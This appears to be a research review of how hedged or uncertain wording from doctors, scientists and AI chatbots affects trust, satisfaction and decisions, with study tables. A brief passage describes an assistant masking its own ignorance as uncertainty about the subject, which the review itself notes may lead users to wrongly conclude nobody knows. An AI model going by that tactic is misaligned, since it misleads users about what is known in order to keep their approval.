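Advisers often express uncertainty with verbal hedges such as "probably", and Oba and Berger argue that earlier research treated all these hedges alike. Some experiments combined several hedges in one message, from "I guess" to "probably", and the results were inconsistent. Oba and Berger sorted hedges by how likely they make a claim sound ("I believe" versus "I guess") and by whether they include "I", "me" or "my" ("looks to me like" versus "looks like").

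In two of their six studies, people had to choose which of two articles to read. The first was longer and paid no extra, but came with a comment from a supposed earlier reader, "This will be a great article." There were 111 people in each study:

| Study | Wording of the comment | Chose the recommended article |
|---|---|---|
| First | No hedge | 63% |
| First | "I believe this will be..." | 63% |
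| First | "I guess this will be..." | 20% |
| Second | No hedge | 68% |
| Second | "Looks to me like this will be..." | 63% |
| Second | "Looks like this will be..." | 44% |

"I guess" clearly carried a penalty. The evidence that "I believe" carries none is weaker, because with about 37 people in each group, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a true drop of 20 percentage points. The 19-point gap between "looks to me like" and "looks like" could also be due to chance (p = 0.10).

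A larger study of 400 people supports the effect of the pronoun. Participants imagined shopping for a product such as a blender and read one comment about it. Comments with a personal hedge, such as "I'd argue", averaged 4.86 on a seven-point scale of persuasiveness, compared with 4.38 for comments with an impersonal hedge, such as "arguably". Participants also thought the people who used personal hedges were more confident. Oba and Berger suggest this is because speakers who present a claim as their own seem willing to stand behind it.

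Personal hedges also helped more when the speaker had more expertise. When an experienced restaurant server recommended a dish, "I feel like" scored 0.84 points higher than "it feels like", but the difference was only 0.33 when the server was new. A later version of the research, with Reihane Boghrati as a third author, found that personal hedges helped less when the speaker was a brand, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Hedging Make You a Better Communicator*. An AI assistant is a company's product but talks like a person, so it is hard to predict which result would apply.

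### Where the findings conflict

Studies conflict most clearly on the effect of hedging in the first person. Oba and Berger found that "I" makes a hedge more persuasive. *Effect of internal and external uncertainties in judgments and decision making* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2011) found the reverse for sports predictions. People judged "It is uncertain that the team will win" more informative than "I am uncertain that the team will win", and were more willing to bet according to it.

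Part of the answer may be that a speaker who says "I'd argue" takes a position, while one who says "I am uncertain" declines to. The subject also matters. A recommendation for a dish is partly a matter of taste, so the speaker's own opinion is the evidence, but a baseball forecast is better when it rests on something other than the speaker's feelings.

Even claims of certainty can be less convincing in the first person. *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) reports nine studies with 2,784 participants, in which "I am certain" was less credible than "it is certain", and people often trusted a plain statement more than one the speaker called certain. Gaertig and Simmons, however, found that "I am very confident" improved ratings. Teigen and Juanchich also describe an earlier study in which listeners gave more weight to personal certainty, and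 another in which this held mainly for experts, while non-experts seemed more trustworthy when they spoke impersonally. The study of experts and the result for restaurant servers suggest that the first person helps mostly when listeners already respect the speaker's judgment.

The two papers also conflict over "probably". Gaertig and Simmons found that it lowered ratings, while Oba and Berger's account implies that a hedge suggesting high likelihood should do little harm. But Oba and Berger didn't compare "probably" with an unhedged claim in their choice studies, so the two papers don't test the same thing.

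### When the answer already exists

Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017), in *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, distinguish internal uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from external uncertainty, which comes from the world. This distinction explains much of what Gaertig and Simmons found. Nobody knows who will win tonight's game, so an adviser who says "57%" may know everything there is to know, while one who says "I am not sure" suggests that someone else might know more.

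Many questions people ask an AI assistant already have an answer. Benadryl either contains an antihistamine or it doesn't, so "there is a 60% chance that it does" can only describe the speaker's ignorance. The confidence heuristic predicts a bigger approval penalty for uncertainty on these questions than on forecasts. Suppose again that half of all advisers are experts. Experts know that a baseball game is hard to call, so suppose they express uncertainty in 90% of their forecasts, and novices in 60%. An uncertain forecast then raises the chance that the adviser is an expert from 50% to 60%. If experts express uncertainty about a drug's ingredients only 10% of the time, and novices still 60%, an uncertain answer lowers that chance from 50% to 14%.

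Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. Palmeira and Heath found that reflective people stopped treating high confidence as a sign of incompetence when the context suggested that the answer could be known with high certainty. On such questions, a cautious adviser would lose their advantage with these listeners.

Teigen and Juanchich asked people which of two men sounded more confident about a driving distance. One man in a pub says that the distance to a town is 50 miles. Another says of a different town, "I am not certain that the distance" is 50 miles. Most people picked the first man. Even when the second man said "I am certain" instead, 58% picked the first. Mentioning certainty can suggest that the speaker is judging or guessing rather than reporting a fact. The question measured how confident the men seemed, not whether people would go back to them for directions.

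The last of Gaertig and Simmons's 2023 studies points the other way. Participants estimated how many of 100 people in an earlier survey had given a particular answer, such as preferring politics to sports. Although the answers already existed and only the adviser's knowledge was in doubt, participants chose the adviser's guess about 41% of the time when it came with an interval, compared with 34.8% without one. But nobody expects an adviser to know exactly how many of 100 strangers prefer politics, so whether the answer is fixed may matter less than whether listeners think a competent adviser would know it. Users may well expect an assistant that can search the web to know what is in a common allergy drug.

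The results for forecasts should therefore apply best to questions on which experts would also be unsure, such as how long a recovery will take or whether a repair is worth the money. They are a poor guide to how users react when an assistant is unsure of a fact, such as a date or an ingredient. Even then, a number may do better than "I'm not sure", since advisers in the sports studies lost no approval by saying "I am 57% confident". But those studies involved forecasts, so they don't settle whether the same is true for facts.

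An assistant could try to avoid the penalty by presenting its own ignorance as doubt about the subject. Users might not notice. In five experiments reported in *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025), people paid little attention to whether an adviser's wording suited the kind of uncertainty involved. But the wording can affect what users do next. If the assistant says "It is unclear whether Benadryl contains an antihistamine" instead of "I'm not sure whether Benadryl contains an antihistamine", a user may conclude that nobody knows and not check the box.

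## How patients and the public react when experts admit uncertainty

Doctors are often unsure, and since the 1980s researchers have studied how patients react when they say so. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, tells them to explain to patients when they are uncertain about a diagnosis. *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty* (2024) found that some doctors thought openness builds trust, while others worried that it makes patients doubt a doctor's competence. There is evidence for both views.

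### Doctors who say they are unsure

Johnson, Levenkron and colleagues (1988), in *Does Physician Uncertainty Affect Patient Satisfaction?*, showed 304 patients in the waiting room of a hospital clinic in Rochester, New York, one of five short videos. In each, a woman with a heart murmur asks a doctor whether she needs antibiotics before dental work, and the doctor ends up prescribing them. The videos differed for only one minute. Afterwards, patients rated the doctor on 19 statements about satisfaction and said how unsure he had seemed, both on scales from 1 to 7:

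| What the doctor did before prescribing | Satisfaction | How unsure he seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Showed no doubt | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Left the room for a minute without saying why | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Said he was unsure and did nothing about it | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Said he was unsure and checked a textbook | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Said he was unsure and checked a computer | 5.0 | 4.1 |

When a doctor admitted doubt and then checked a textbook, satisfaction fell by 0.6 points, about two thirds of a standard deviation. When the doctor used a computer instead, it fell by only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Satisfaction did not fall when the doctor left the room, even though a doctor might do that to look something up or ask a colleague out of the patient's sight.

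The choice of video explained only 7% of the variation in patients' satisfaction, while how unsure the doctor seemed explained 22%. The second figure is hard to interpret, because patients who disliked the doctor for some other reason may also have called him unsure. After Johnson and colleagues adjusted for how unsure he seemed, satisfaction differed significantly only between the video in which he showed no doubt and the one in which he raised a doubt and did nothing about it. Patients may therefore object partly to a doctor not acting on a doubt he has raised.

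The 19 statements covered whether the viewer would follow the doctor's instructions and go back to him, and whether he seemed competent and respectful. The researchers averaged them all into one score, so the study can't show whether the doctor would have lost any patients.

Some signs of doubt seem to damage patients' confidence more than others. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* (Cox, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2002 study in which Ogden and colleagues asked 66 general practitioners and 550 patients in south-east England how 14 such signs would affect a patient's confidence in the doctor. Eight were actions by the doctor, such as looking in a book, and six were phrases. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine* lists the phrases, which range from "I think this might be..." to "I do not know".

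Both doctors and patients expected phrases such as "Let's see what happens" to do the most harm, and patients expected more harm than doctors did. This phrase gives the patient neither a diagnosis nor anything to do, although waiting is often sensible because most symptoms that people see a general practitioner about clear up within three months.

Ogden's patients thought that a doctor's use of a book or computer would do no harm and might help, which seems to contradict the textbook's low score in Johnson's experiment. However, Johnson's doctor first said that he didn't know, while Ogden's patients rated looking something up as a separate item. Ogden's patients were also guessing how they would react, and they may have imagined their own doctor rather than a stranger on a screen.

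In a 2018 experiment, Bhise and colleagues gave each of 71 American parents one of three versions of a case about a child with stomach pain. The doctor was "not sure" of the diagnosis, listed several possible diseases, or named the "most likely" one. Parents who got "not sure" thought the doctor less competent, trusted the doctor less and were less inclined to follow instructions than parents in either other group. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, a review of 19 studies by Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues (2022), includes this experiment.

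This result matches the difference that the experiments on sports forecasts found between an unsure adviser and uncertain advice. It doesn't show that hedging in general lowers parents' opinion of a doctor, because no parent in the experiment saw a confident diagnosis. The experiment also had only about 24 parents per group, too few to establish that listing several diseases works as well as naming the most likely one.

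### A video experiment with the opposite result

In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) showed 111 members of the British public two videos of the same consultation, about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor acknowledged uncertainty about the diagnosis in one video but not in the other. About 64% of participants preferred the doctor who acknowledged uncertainty.

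The same video worried people more, by 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but it didn't lower their opinion of the doctor. On average, perceived competence was 0.35 points higher, trust 0.17 points higher and satisfaction 0.21 points higher, though all three differences could be due to chance. The 99% confidence intervals include drops of at most 0.06 points in competence, 0.30 in trust and 0.35 in satisfaction, so a large loss of approval is very unlikely in this experiment.

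Several features of the study favoured the open doctor. This doctor gave details along with the doubts, such as which serious diseases were unlikely, and participants most often said they preferred this doctor because they felt better informed. They may have been responding to the information rather than the admission of doubt. They also saw both versions, so they knew what the less open doctor had left out, which a patient normally wouldn't know. Three quarters of the participants had a university degree.

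### What happens in real consultations

In real consultations, doctors choose when to admit doubt and to whom. *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters* (Gordon and colleagues, 2000) analysed audiotapes of 216 patients' visits to 43 doctors at a university-affiliated clinic. The doctors expressed uncertainty in 71% of visits, and patients whose doctors expressed more uncertainty were more satisfied.

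But the doctors who voiced more uncertainty also gave more information, said more positive things and did more to treat the patient as a partner. Once the researchers controlled for these differences, uncertainty no longer predicted satisfaction. The doctors also voiced more uncertainty to patients who wanted more information and asked more questions. If doctors tend to share their doubts with patients who want to hear them, these recordings are weak evidence of how patients would react if doctors shared their doubts with everyone.

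Dahm and colleagues describe two other studies that used recordings. In 2007, Epstein and colleagues recorded 100 American doctors talking to actors who played patients, and surveyed 4,746 real patients. Doctors who admitted uncertainty did not get lower ratings for trust, knowledge or satisfaction. The survey measured doctors' general reputations, so it could easily have missed the effect of a single "I don't know". In 2013, Cousin and colleagues studied 36 general practitioners in Switzerland and 69 of their patients. Doctors' expressions of uncertainty were linked to lower satisfaction only when the doctor was a woman and the patient was a man. The sample was small, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that some of the drop in satisfaction may come from what patients already believe about the speaker.

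The clearest sign that admitting uncertainty can leave real patients less satisfied with their decisions comes from Politi, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *Communicating uncertainty can lead to less decision satisfaction*. They observed 75 women discussing a decision with one of five breast surgeons. The evidence favoured no single option in these decisions, such as whether to remove the whole breast or only the tumours. One to two weeks later, before any operation, the researchers asked each woman how satisfied she was with the decision.

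Among the 46 women with cancer, those whose surgeons had said more about uncertainty were less likely to be highly satisfied with their decision. The researchers found no such pattern among the 29 women deciding about prevention. Surgeons may have said more about uncertainty when the choice was harder, and a hard choice could lower satisfaction by itself. Because the women rated the decision rather than the surgeon, a woman could also appreciate her surgeon's honesty and still be unhappy that no option was clearly best.

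The women who heard more about uncertainty were no more or less likely to follow the recommendation in their medical records or to choose the more aggressive treatment. Politi and colleagues question whether satisfaction is a good test of a decision, and mention alternatives, such as whether patients understand their options and get the treatment that fits their preferences. A patient could meet those standards and still be less satisfied.

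### Wording, familiarity and a plan

Differences in wording explain some of the disagreement between studies. The unpopular doctor in Bhise's study said only that they were "not sure". Most people preferred the doctor in the 2025 videos, who used words like "likely" and "unlikely" about particular diseases. A patient who hears that cancer is unlikely knows that the doctor has considered it. Several participants in the Cox experiment said that if the doctor hadn't mentioned cancer, they would have gone home and worried about it or looked it up.

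How well patients know the doctor probably matters too. Gordon's patients saw the same doctors regularly, so one admission of doubt was a small part of what they knew about them. Johnson's patients had only watched the doctor on video for about five minutes. In Ogden's study, the patients who expected signs of doubt to do the most harm to their confidence had known their doctor for less time, but they were also younger, so the length of the relationship may not fully explain the difference.

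Many doctors believe that patients accept doubt more easily if it comes with a plan. Dahm and colleagues cite interviews in which children's doctors said they relied on listening and planning when parents became frightened or frustrated. In the breast surgery study, uncertainty was linked to a smaller drop in satisfaction when the surgeon involved the woman more in the decision. Politi, a psychologist who has counselled cancer patients, later wrote that admitting uncertainty can lower satisfaction at first, but that including it in a treatment plan lessens the effect.

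There is less experimental evidence for this. Johnson's experiment comes closest to testing it, since three of its doctors admitted the same doubt and only two of them tried to resolve it. The doctor who checked the computer scored higher than the one who did nothing, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and the doctor who checked the textbook scored lowest of all. A better test would give everyone the same "I'm not sure" and vary only whether the doctor then explains what to do next, when to come back and what would settle the question.

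### Ranges and warnings from scientists

Statisticians and scientists usually speak to people they will never meet, and they can often put a number on their doubt. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether a number works better than words. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people. One version added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Another said that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be "somewhat higher or lower". These are the average ratings across the three topics:

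| What readers saw | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The estimate and a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The estimate and the verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain, but had no significant effect on trust in the number and almost none on trust in the writers. The verbal statement clearly lowered trust in the number and, a little, in the writers. A second experiment confirmed the verbal statement's effect on trust in the number, but not its effect on trust in the writers.

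The words may do worse than the range because they leave readers to guess how large the doubt is. The range goes less than 5% either way, while "somewhat higher or lower" could mean 5% or 50%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment, halving or doubling the range, or changing "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot", had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed. When people don't know how precise such figures normally are, they apparently notice that there is doubt but pay little attention to how much.

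*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) reports that putting "estimated" or "around" in front of a number didn't change how much people trusted the number or its source. Perhaps readers hardly notice such mild words, just as the readers of health chatbots missed "probably". The article also describes an experiment in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists in general less than people who saw a single figure. Gaertig and Simmons, however, had found that an interval made people follow a forecast of COVID-19 deaths slightly more. Both results can be right, since people can use a forecast and still think less of scientists as a group.

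Scientists may also doubt the evidence behind a number, and this doubt is harder to express as a range. In *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) studied this in three experiments with 6,489 people in the United Kingdom. Everyone read an estimate of how many people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die (eight in 100 at the time of the first experiment). Some also read that the quality of the evidence behind the estimate was high, low or uncertain.

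People who read that the quality of the evidence was low or uncertain trusted the information less and used it less in their decisions. Giving a reason, such as disagreement between experts, didn't change this. People who read that the quality was high reacted much like people who read nothing about quality. They seem to have assumed that the evidence was good unless told otherwise. An organization that honestly labels all its evidence would then lose trust in its weak findings without gaining trust in its strong ones.

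People weren't necessarily wrong to trust the information less, since weak evidence deserves less trust. Their lower trust in the information also doesn't show that they thought less of the scientists for admitting uncertainty.

### People who want to hear about doubt and people who don't

An average rating can stay the same even when people react in opposite ways. If 60% of people rate an adviser one point higher for admitting doubt and 40% rate the adviser one and a half points lower, the average doesn't change, but a business could still suffer if the 40% left.

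Reactions to official risk estimates seem to divide this way. A 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues describes surveys about environmental health risks in which officials gave a range instead of a single figure. Depending on the survey, 25% to 49% of people took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In the 2025 video experiment, too, more than a third of participants preferred the doctor who acknowledged no doubt. One complained that the other doctor "flip-flopped" between saying that nothing was wrong and that something might be.

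It is hard to predict who will react badly to uncertainty, but patients' expectations of experts offer one clue. Johnson and colleagues found that the more strongly patients believed a doctor should know the answer to every medical question, the less satisfied they were with a doctor who left his doubt unresolved or opened a textbook. Patients with this belief liked the doctor who used a computer better than other patients did, perhaps because people in 1986 associated computers with up-to-date knowledge rather than ignorance.

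General traits have been less useful for predicting reactions. The 2025 experiment included a 12-item questionnaire on how badly people tolerate uncertainty, and the scores didn't predict which doctor they preferred. Findings on education conflict. Van der Bles and colleagues describe focus groups about breast screening in which less-educated women found a confidence interval confusing and trusted the information less, while more-educated women tended to want the interval. In Politi's study, however, hearing more about uncertainty was associated with lower satisfaction among more-educated women.

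Three of the publications covered by *A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians’ communication of uncertainty* advise doctors to adapt to each person, for example by using softer wording with patients who find doubt hard to bear. Cox and colleagues warn that guessing what patients want to know from their background could mean telling less to groups that already hear less. Studies have found that Black patients get less information from their doctors than white patients do. Asking patients what they want to know doesn't fully work either, because they can't ask about a risk they have never heard of. Few people know, for instance, that a normal brain scan doesn't completely rule out a bleed. Cox and colleagues conclude that doctors should lean towards saying more.

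### What a doctor has that a chatbot lacks

A patient who hears "I'm not sure" from a doctor can ask what happens next. An AI product can quite easily offer next steps too, by following a hedge with something to check, a sign to watch for or a person to call. It can also look things up before it answers, as Johnson's doctor might have done when he left the room, and hedge only if the search doesn't settle the question. Users can also ask a chatbot follow-up questions, although it can't examine them or order a test.

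Continuing care is harder for AI to imitate. A regular doctor learns which patients want to hear every possibility and which want only the likely one. An assistant with a memory could learn this too, but current ones are not good at it. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistants over 99 sessions with each of four simulated users. Each user had fixed preferences, such as how much the assistant should explain and when it should ask before acting, and revealed them mainly through reactions. Assistants that searched a store of past conversations were no better at choosing what the user wanted than assistants with no memory. Those that kept notes in files did better, but also applied preferences where they didn't belong.

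Credentials also limit how much trust a doctor loses by hedging. In the earlier example of experts and novices, one hedge cut the chance that an adviser was an expert from 50% to 20%. If a medical licence raised the starting chance to 95%, the same hedge would lower it only to 83%. A company could get some of the same benefit by publishing its assistant's accuracy on medical questions. But a licence sets a minimum standard for every doctor, while an assistant's average score may hide subjects on which it does badly.

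An AI assistant's wording cannot provide the accountability that comes with a doctor's legal liability. Johnson and colleagues point out that telling patients about uncertainty protects doctors legally if a treatment turns out badly, so doctors also have a selfish reason to hedge. But a patient can still sue a careless doctor, and a regulator can withdraw the doctor's licence. An AI company could offer something similar only by accepting responsibility for its assistant's mistakes, for example by promising to compensate users. Such a promise might reassure people like the few participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment who suspected the system was hedging to avoid blame.

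## Experiments on chatbots that say they are not sure

Expressing doubt could lower approval of a chatbot more than approval of a doctor, because a chatbot lacks a doctor's credentials. Researchers have tested this by showing people the same chatbot answers with and without hedges. The 2023 experiment by Kim and colleagues is still the most informative, because it measured both how much hedges lowered approval of the system and how much they helped its users. Most later experiments are smaller, and their results differ on whether expressing doubt lowers approval.

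### A loss and a gain in the same experiment

Of the eight medical questions in the experiment, Copilot had answered four correctly and four wrongly, so anyone who always agreed with the system would have scored 50%. Two groups saw hedges on half of the answers. Participants rated their willingness to use the system (trust intention) and its trustworthiness (trust belief). An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that saw no hedges:

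| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust intention (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |
| Trust belief (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Final answer matched the system's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
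| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57* |

First-person hedges lowered trust intention by 0.34 points, about a third of a standard deviation, which moved the average from slightly willing to slightly unwilling. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen no hedges would be more willing to use the system about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if hedges made no difference. Each group had only about 100 people, so the true drop could be from about 0.1 to 0.6 points.

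The people who saw first-person hedges also answered more questions correctly. Each person answered eight questions, so the gain of 8.9 percentage points is about seven more right answers for every ten people.

Impersonal hedges caused no such loss. Trust intention was slightly higher than with no hedges, and the groups were large enough to make a true loss of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The evidence that these hedges help users is weaker, since the four-point gain in accuracy could be due to chance. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of hedge could also be due to chance, but the difference in trust intention was significant. A company that wanted to hedge while losing as little trust as possible would therefore choose "It's not clear, but...", even where the doubt was the system's own.

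The two wordings may have different effects because first-person hedges lead more people to blame the AI. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limits, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. One participant who saw first-person hedges called the system "very non-committal". Wasted time is a less likely reason, because all three groups with AI spent about two minutes on each question, although the researchers consider their timings rough.

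Hedges also didn't make the system seem more open. Participants rated whether they understood what its answers were based on and when those answers might be wrong. The average was 4.04 out of 5 without hedges and 3.93 with first-person hedges. People who saw no hedges were therefore fairly sure they could tell when the system might be wrong, so they had little reason to welcome a warning. Yet they accepted about two thirds of its wrong answers.

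### An assistant that was wrong half the time

People without AI got 74.2% of the questions right, slightly more than those who saw first-person hedges, and they worked faster. The hedges mostly undid the harm the system had caused. Participants who became less willing to use it were being sensible, so the drop in trust intention may partly reflect how bad the system was. With an accurate assistant, the same hedges might cause a smaller drop, because users would have more reasons to come back, or a larger one, because they would expect it to know the answer.

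The gain in accuracy also depends on how often the system is wrong. When the system's answer was wrong, people in the first-person group got the question right 43.6% of the time without a hedge and 52.0% with one. When the system's answer was right, a hedge lowered their score from 92.2% to 89.2%. If people reacted the same way to a better system, randomly placed hedges would stop helping once it was right about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, which led people away from right answers more often, the threshold would be about 57%.

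An assistant that hedged mainly on its wrong answers could do better than this. When Poelitz and colleagues hedged only the moves they knew were wrong, acceptance of those moves fell from 59% to 34%.

Some of the benefit in Kim and colleagues' experiment seems to have come from general wariness. People in the first-person group were right about as often on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), and both figures are well above the 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge. The pattern is clearest for wrong answers that carried no hedge:

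| Group | Got the question right despite an unhedged wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No hedges on any answer | 33.0% |
| Impersonal hedges on other answers | 32.8% |
| First-person hedges on other answers | 43.6% |

Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have led people to check the others as well, while "It's not clear" affected only the answers that contained it. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and the differences could be due to chance. If they are real, they would explain why first-person hedges both lowered trust intention and raised accuracy. People who decided that the system was unreliable would check it more and want to use it less. It would then be hard for a company to use this wording to improve accuracy without losing users' approval.

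The participants also differed from ordinary users. They were American crowd workers with excellent records on earlier tasks, and the researchers discarded 252 of the 656 responses for failing preset quality checks. The participants answered somebody else's questions for a fixed $5. Someone asking about their own chest pain might be more grateful for an honest "I'm not sure", or more annoyed by it.

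### What people say they would do

In the groups with AI in Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants reported basing their answers on the linked sources about two thirds of the time, but they clicked on a link only about a third of the time. Some had apparently read just the titles of the links. If people describe what they have just done this loosely, their predictions about whether they will use a product again may also be unreliable.

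People in the first-person group reported using the system's answer 57% of the time when it was hedged and 73% when it wasn't. They reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A company that earns money when people stay in its product could dislike this result even if users were happy with it.

General warnings can also lower trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested messages about the risks of using language models for health information. These messages lowered trust on every scale, including belief in the models' general qualities. Hedges had not changed that belief in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The messages also didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use a model. Replacing hedges with a general warning may therefore not protect users' approval of an assistant.

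### A game in which moderate doubt did best

The results of Xu, Song and Lee (2025) seem to contradict the idea that expressing uncertainty loses approval. They had 156 people play Codenames, a game in which players work out which words on a board a one-word clue refers to. An AI helped them by making suggestions that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and game performance than either low or high uncertainty, whether or not the AI was accurate.

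The experiment had three levels of uncertainty, so about 52 people would have seen each one. With groups of that size, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which is larger than the drop that Kim and colleagues found. The result is therefore better evidence that expressing moderate doubt can help in this game than that it helps in general.

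The game itself probably explains part of the difference. The clue "river" might refer to "bank" or to "Amazon", and even an excellent player can't be certain which, so an adviser who says "It could be 'bank'" is describing the situation correctly. Kim and colleagues' questions, however, had definite answers. The player can also judge whether "bank" fits the clue, while few people can judge from memory whether a drug contains an antihistamine.

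The two experiments probably also used hedges of different strength. "I'm not sure, but I would guess" expresses a lot of doubt, so it may be closer to Xu and colleagues' high uncertainty, which also did worse than medium uncertainty. If so, both experiments found that strong doubt loses approval, and they differ only on whether mild doubt does.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a confident answer. Kim and colleagues compared hedges with a plain "Yes" or "No". If Xu and colleagues' least uncertain answers used phrases such as "I'm sure that", they may have sounded boastful. Rathi and colleagues found that people tend to rely more on a plain answer than on an emphatic one, so a moderate hedge could do better than "I'm sure" and still do worse than a plain answer.

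Researchers disagree about which phrases belong in the middle of the scale from confident to hedged. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment on the tone of AI explanations, counts "likely" and "suggests" as neutral and reserves the hedged category for words such as "might" and "perhaps". Other researchers would call "likely" a hedge. To settle the disagreement, an experiment would have to test the same set of phrases, along with answers that have no confidence phrase, on both guesses and facts.

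Xu and colleagues recommend putting accuracy first, especially when the task is hard or the AI is weak, and they don't treat moderate hedging as a substitute for being right.

### Doubt about the reasoning

Many current models show a chain of reasoning along with the answer, which gives them another place to express doubt. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, gave 68 people six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each answer came with a few steps of reasoning. The researchers ended the reasoning with a sentence of certainty ("I feel very certain about how I think about this question"), a sentence of doubt ("I'm somewhat hesitant...") or neither. Everyone saw all three versions:

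| Measure | Certain | No comment | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the answer (1–5) | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.75 |
| Trust in the AI system (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.76 | 3.55 |
| Confidence in own decision (1–7) | 5.96 | 5.59 | 5.31 |
| Accepted the answer | 96% | 91% | 84% |

One hesitant sentence lowered trust in the system by 0.21 points. Trust intention fell by more in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but people there had seen four hedges, and the question was different. A sentence of certainty raised trust by about as much as the hesitant one lowered it, so the gap in trust between a hesitant assistant and a certain one was about twice the gap between a hesitant assistant and one that said nothing about its certainty.

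Sun and colleagues also planted mistakes in half of the reasoning. In the Miami example, the flawed version places the city in California but still puts it on the Atlantic and reaches the right answer. Flawed reasoning lowered trust in the system by 0.23 points and acceptance of the answer by eight percentage points. Adding a sentence of doubt lowered acceptance by nearly as much, seven points. Some people may have missed the mistakes, or never opened the reasoning in the version that kept it behind a button, so an error that everyone noticed could well lower acceptance more than a hedge does.

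In that example the answer was right even when the reasoning wasn't. If the answers to all the questions were right, every rejection was a mistake. Adding a sentence of doubt raised the number of rejections from about 12 to about 22 out of the 136 decisions in each version, so hedging would then have reduced trust in the system somewhat and given its users worse results.

Participants' comments about expressions of uncertainty were more favorable than their ratings. When the researchers asked which features of the reasoning had helped, several participants mentioned statements of uncertainty, and one said that these showed how much to trust the AI. A person can find a warning useful and still trust the answer less because of it. A company that only asked its users whether they wanted an assistant to admit doubt could therefore overestimate how highly they would rate one that did.

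### Two small tests of behaviour

Hedging may not protect users from a wrong answer that is otherwise well argued. Nguyen and Do, in *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave Vietnamese undergraduates one hard multiple-choice question about an English text. The AI's response, written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, argued for a wrong option in either an assertive or a hesitant tone. Of the 49 students who saw the assertive version, 45% chose the right answer, compared with 30% of the 30 who saw the hesitant version. In the assertive group, 35% chose the AI's wrong answer, compared with 40% in the hesitant group.

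The data are too limited to support Nguyen and Do's suggestion that hesitant language can make an AI seem humble and therefore more persuasive. With so few students, the true effect of the hesitant tone on right answers could be anywhere from a drop of about 36 points to a rise of about 7. The experiment also used only one question, so the result may depend on that text and that argument. Still, it found no sign that hedges helped, even though it should have favoured them, because every AI answer was wrong and hedges could not make students doubt a right one.

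The other test suggests that hedges can make people check sources if checking is easy. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, gave six people in South Korea quiz questions with answers from a version of ChatGPT. Participants couldn't search the web, but they could press a button to see the cited source. They pressed it for 30% of answers without a hedge and 70% of answers with "I'm not sure". In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, first-person hedges didn't increase clicks on the linked sources, perhaps because people could search the web themselves instead.

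Sohn and colleagues also report that hedges lowered acceptance more when the cited source was unrelated to the answer. People accepted six fewer answers out of 60 in that case, and four fewer when the source supported the answer. A difference of two answers among six people is no evidence that hedges made them more discerning. The rise in source checking is much larger, but that result also needs to be replicated with more people.

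### The experiments side by side

Only some of these experiments measured approval. The changes below are relative to the wording listed second in each row, and "n.s." means that the difference could be due to chance:

| Experiment | People compared | Wording compared | Change in approval | Change in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 196 | "I'm not sure, but..." on half of the answers, or plain answers | Trust intention down 0.34 on a five-point scale | Right answers up 8.9 points |
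| Kim and colleagues | 198 | "It's not clear, but..." on half of the answers, or plain answers | Trust intention up 0.11 (n.s.) | Right answers up 4.0 points (n.s.) |
| Xu and colleagues | 156 | Medium uncertainty, or low and high uncertainty | Trust and satisfaction higher | Performance better |
| Sun and colleagues | 68 | A hesitant sentence after the reasoning, or no comment | Trust in the system down 0.21 on a five-point scale | Acceptance down 7 points |
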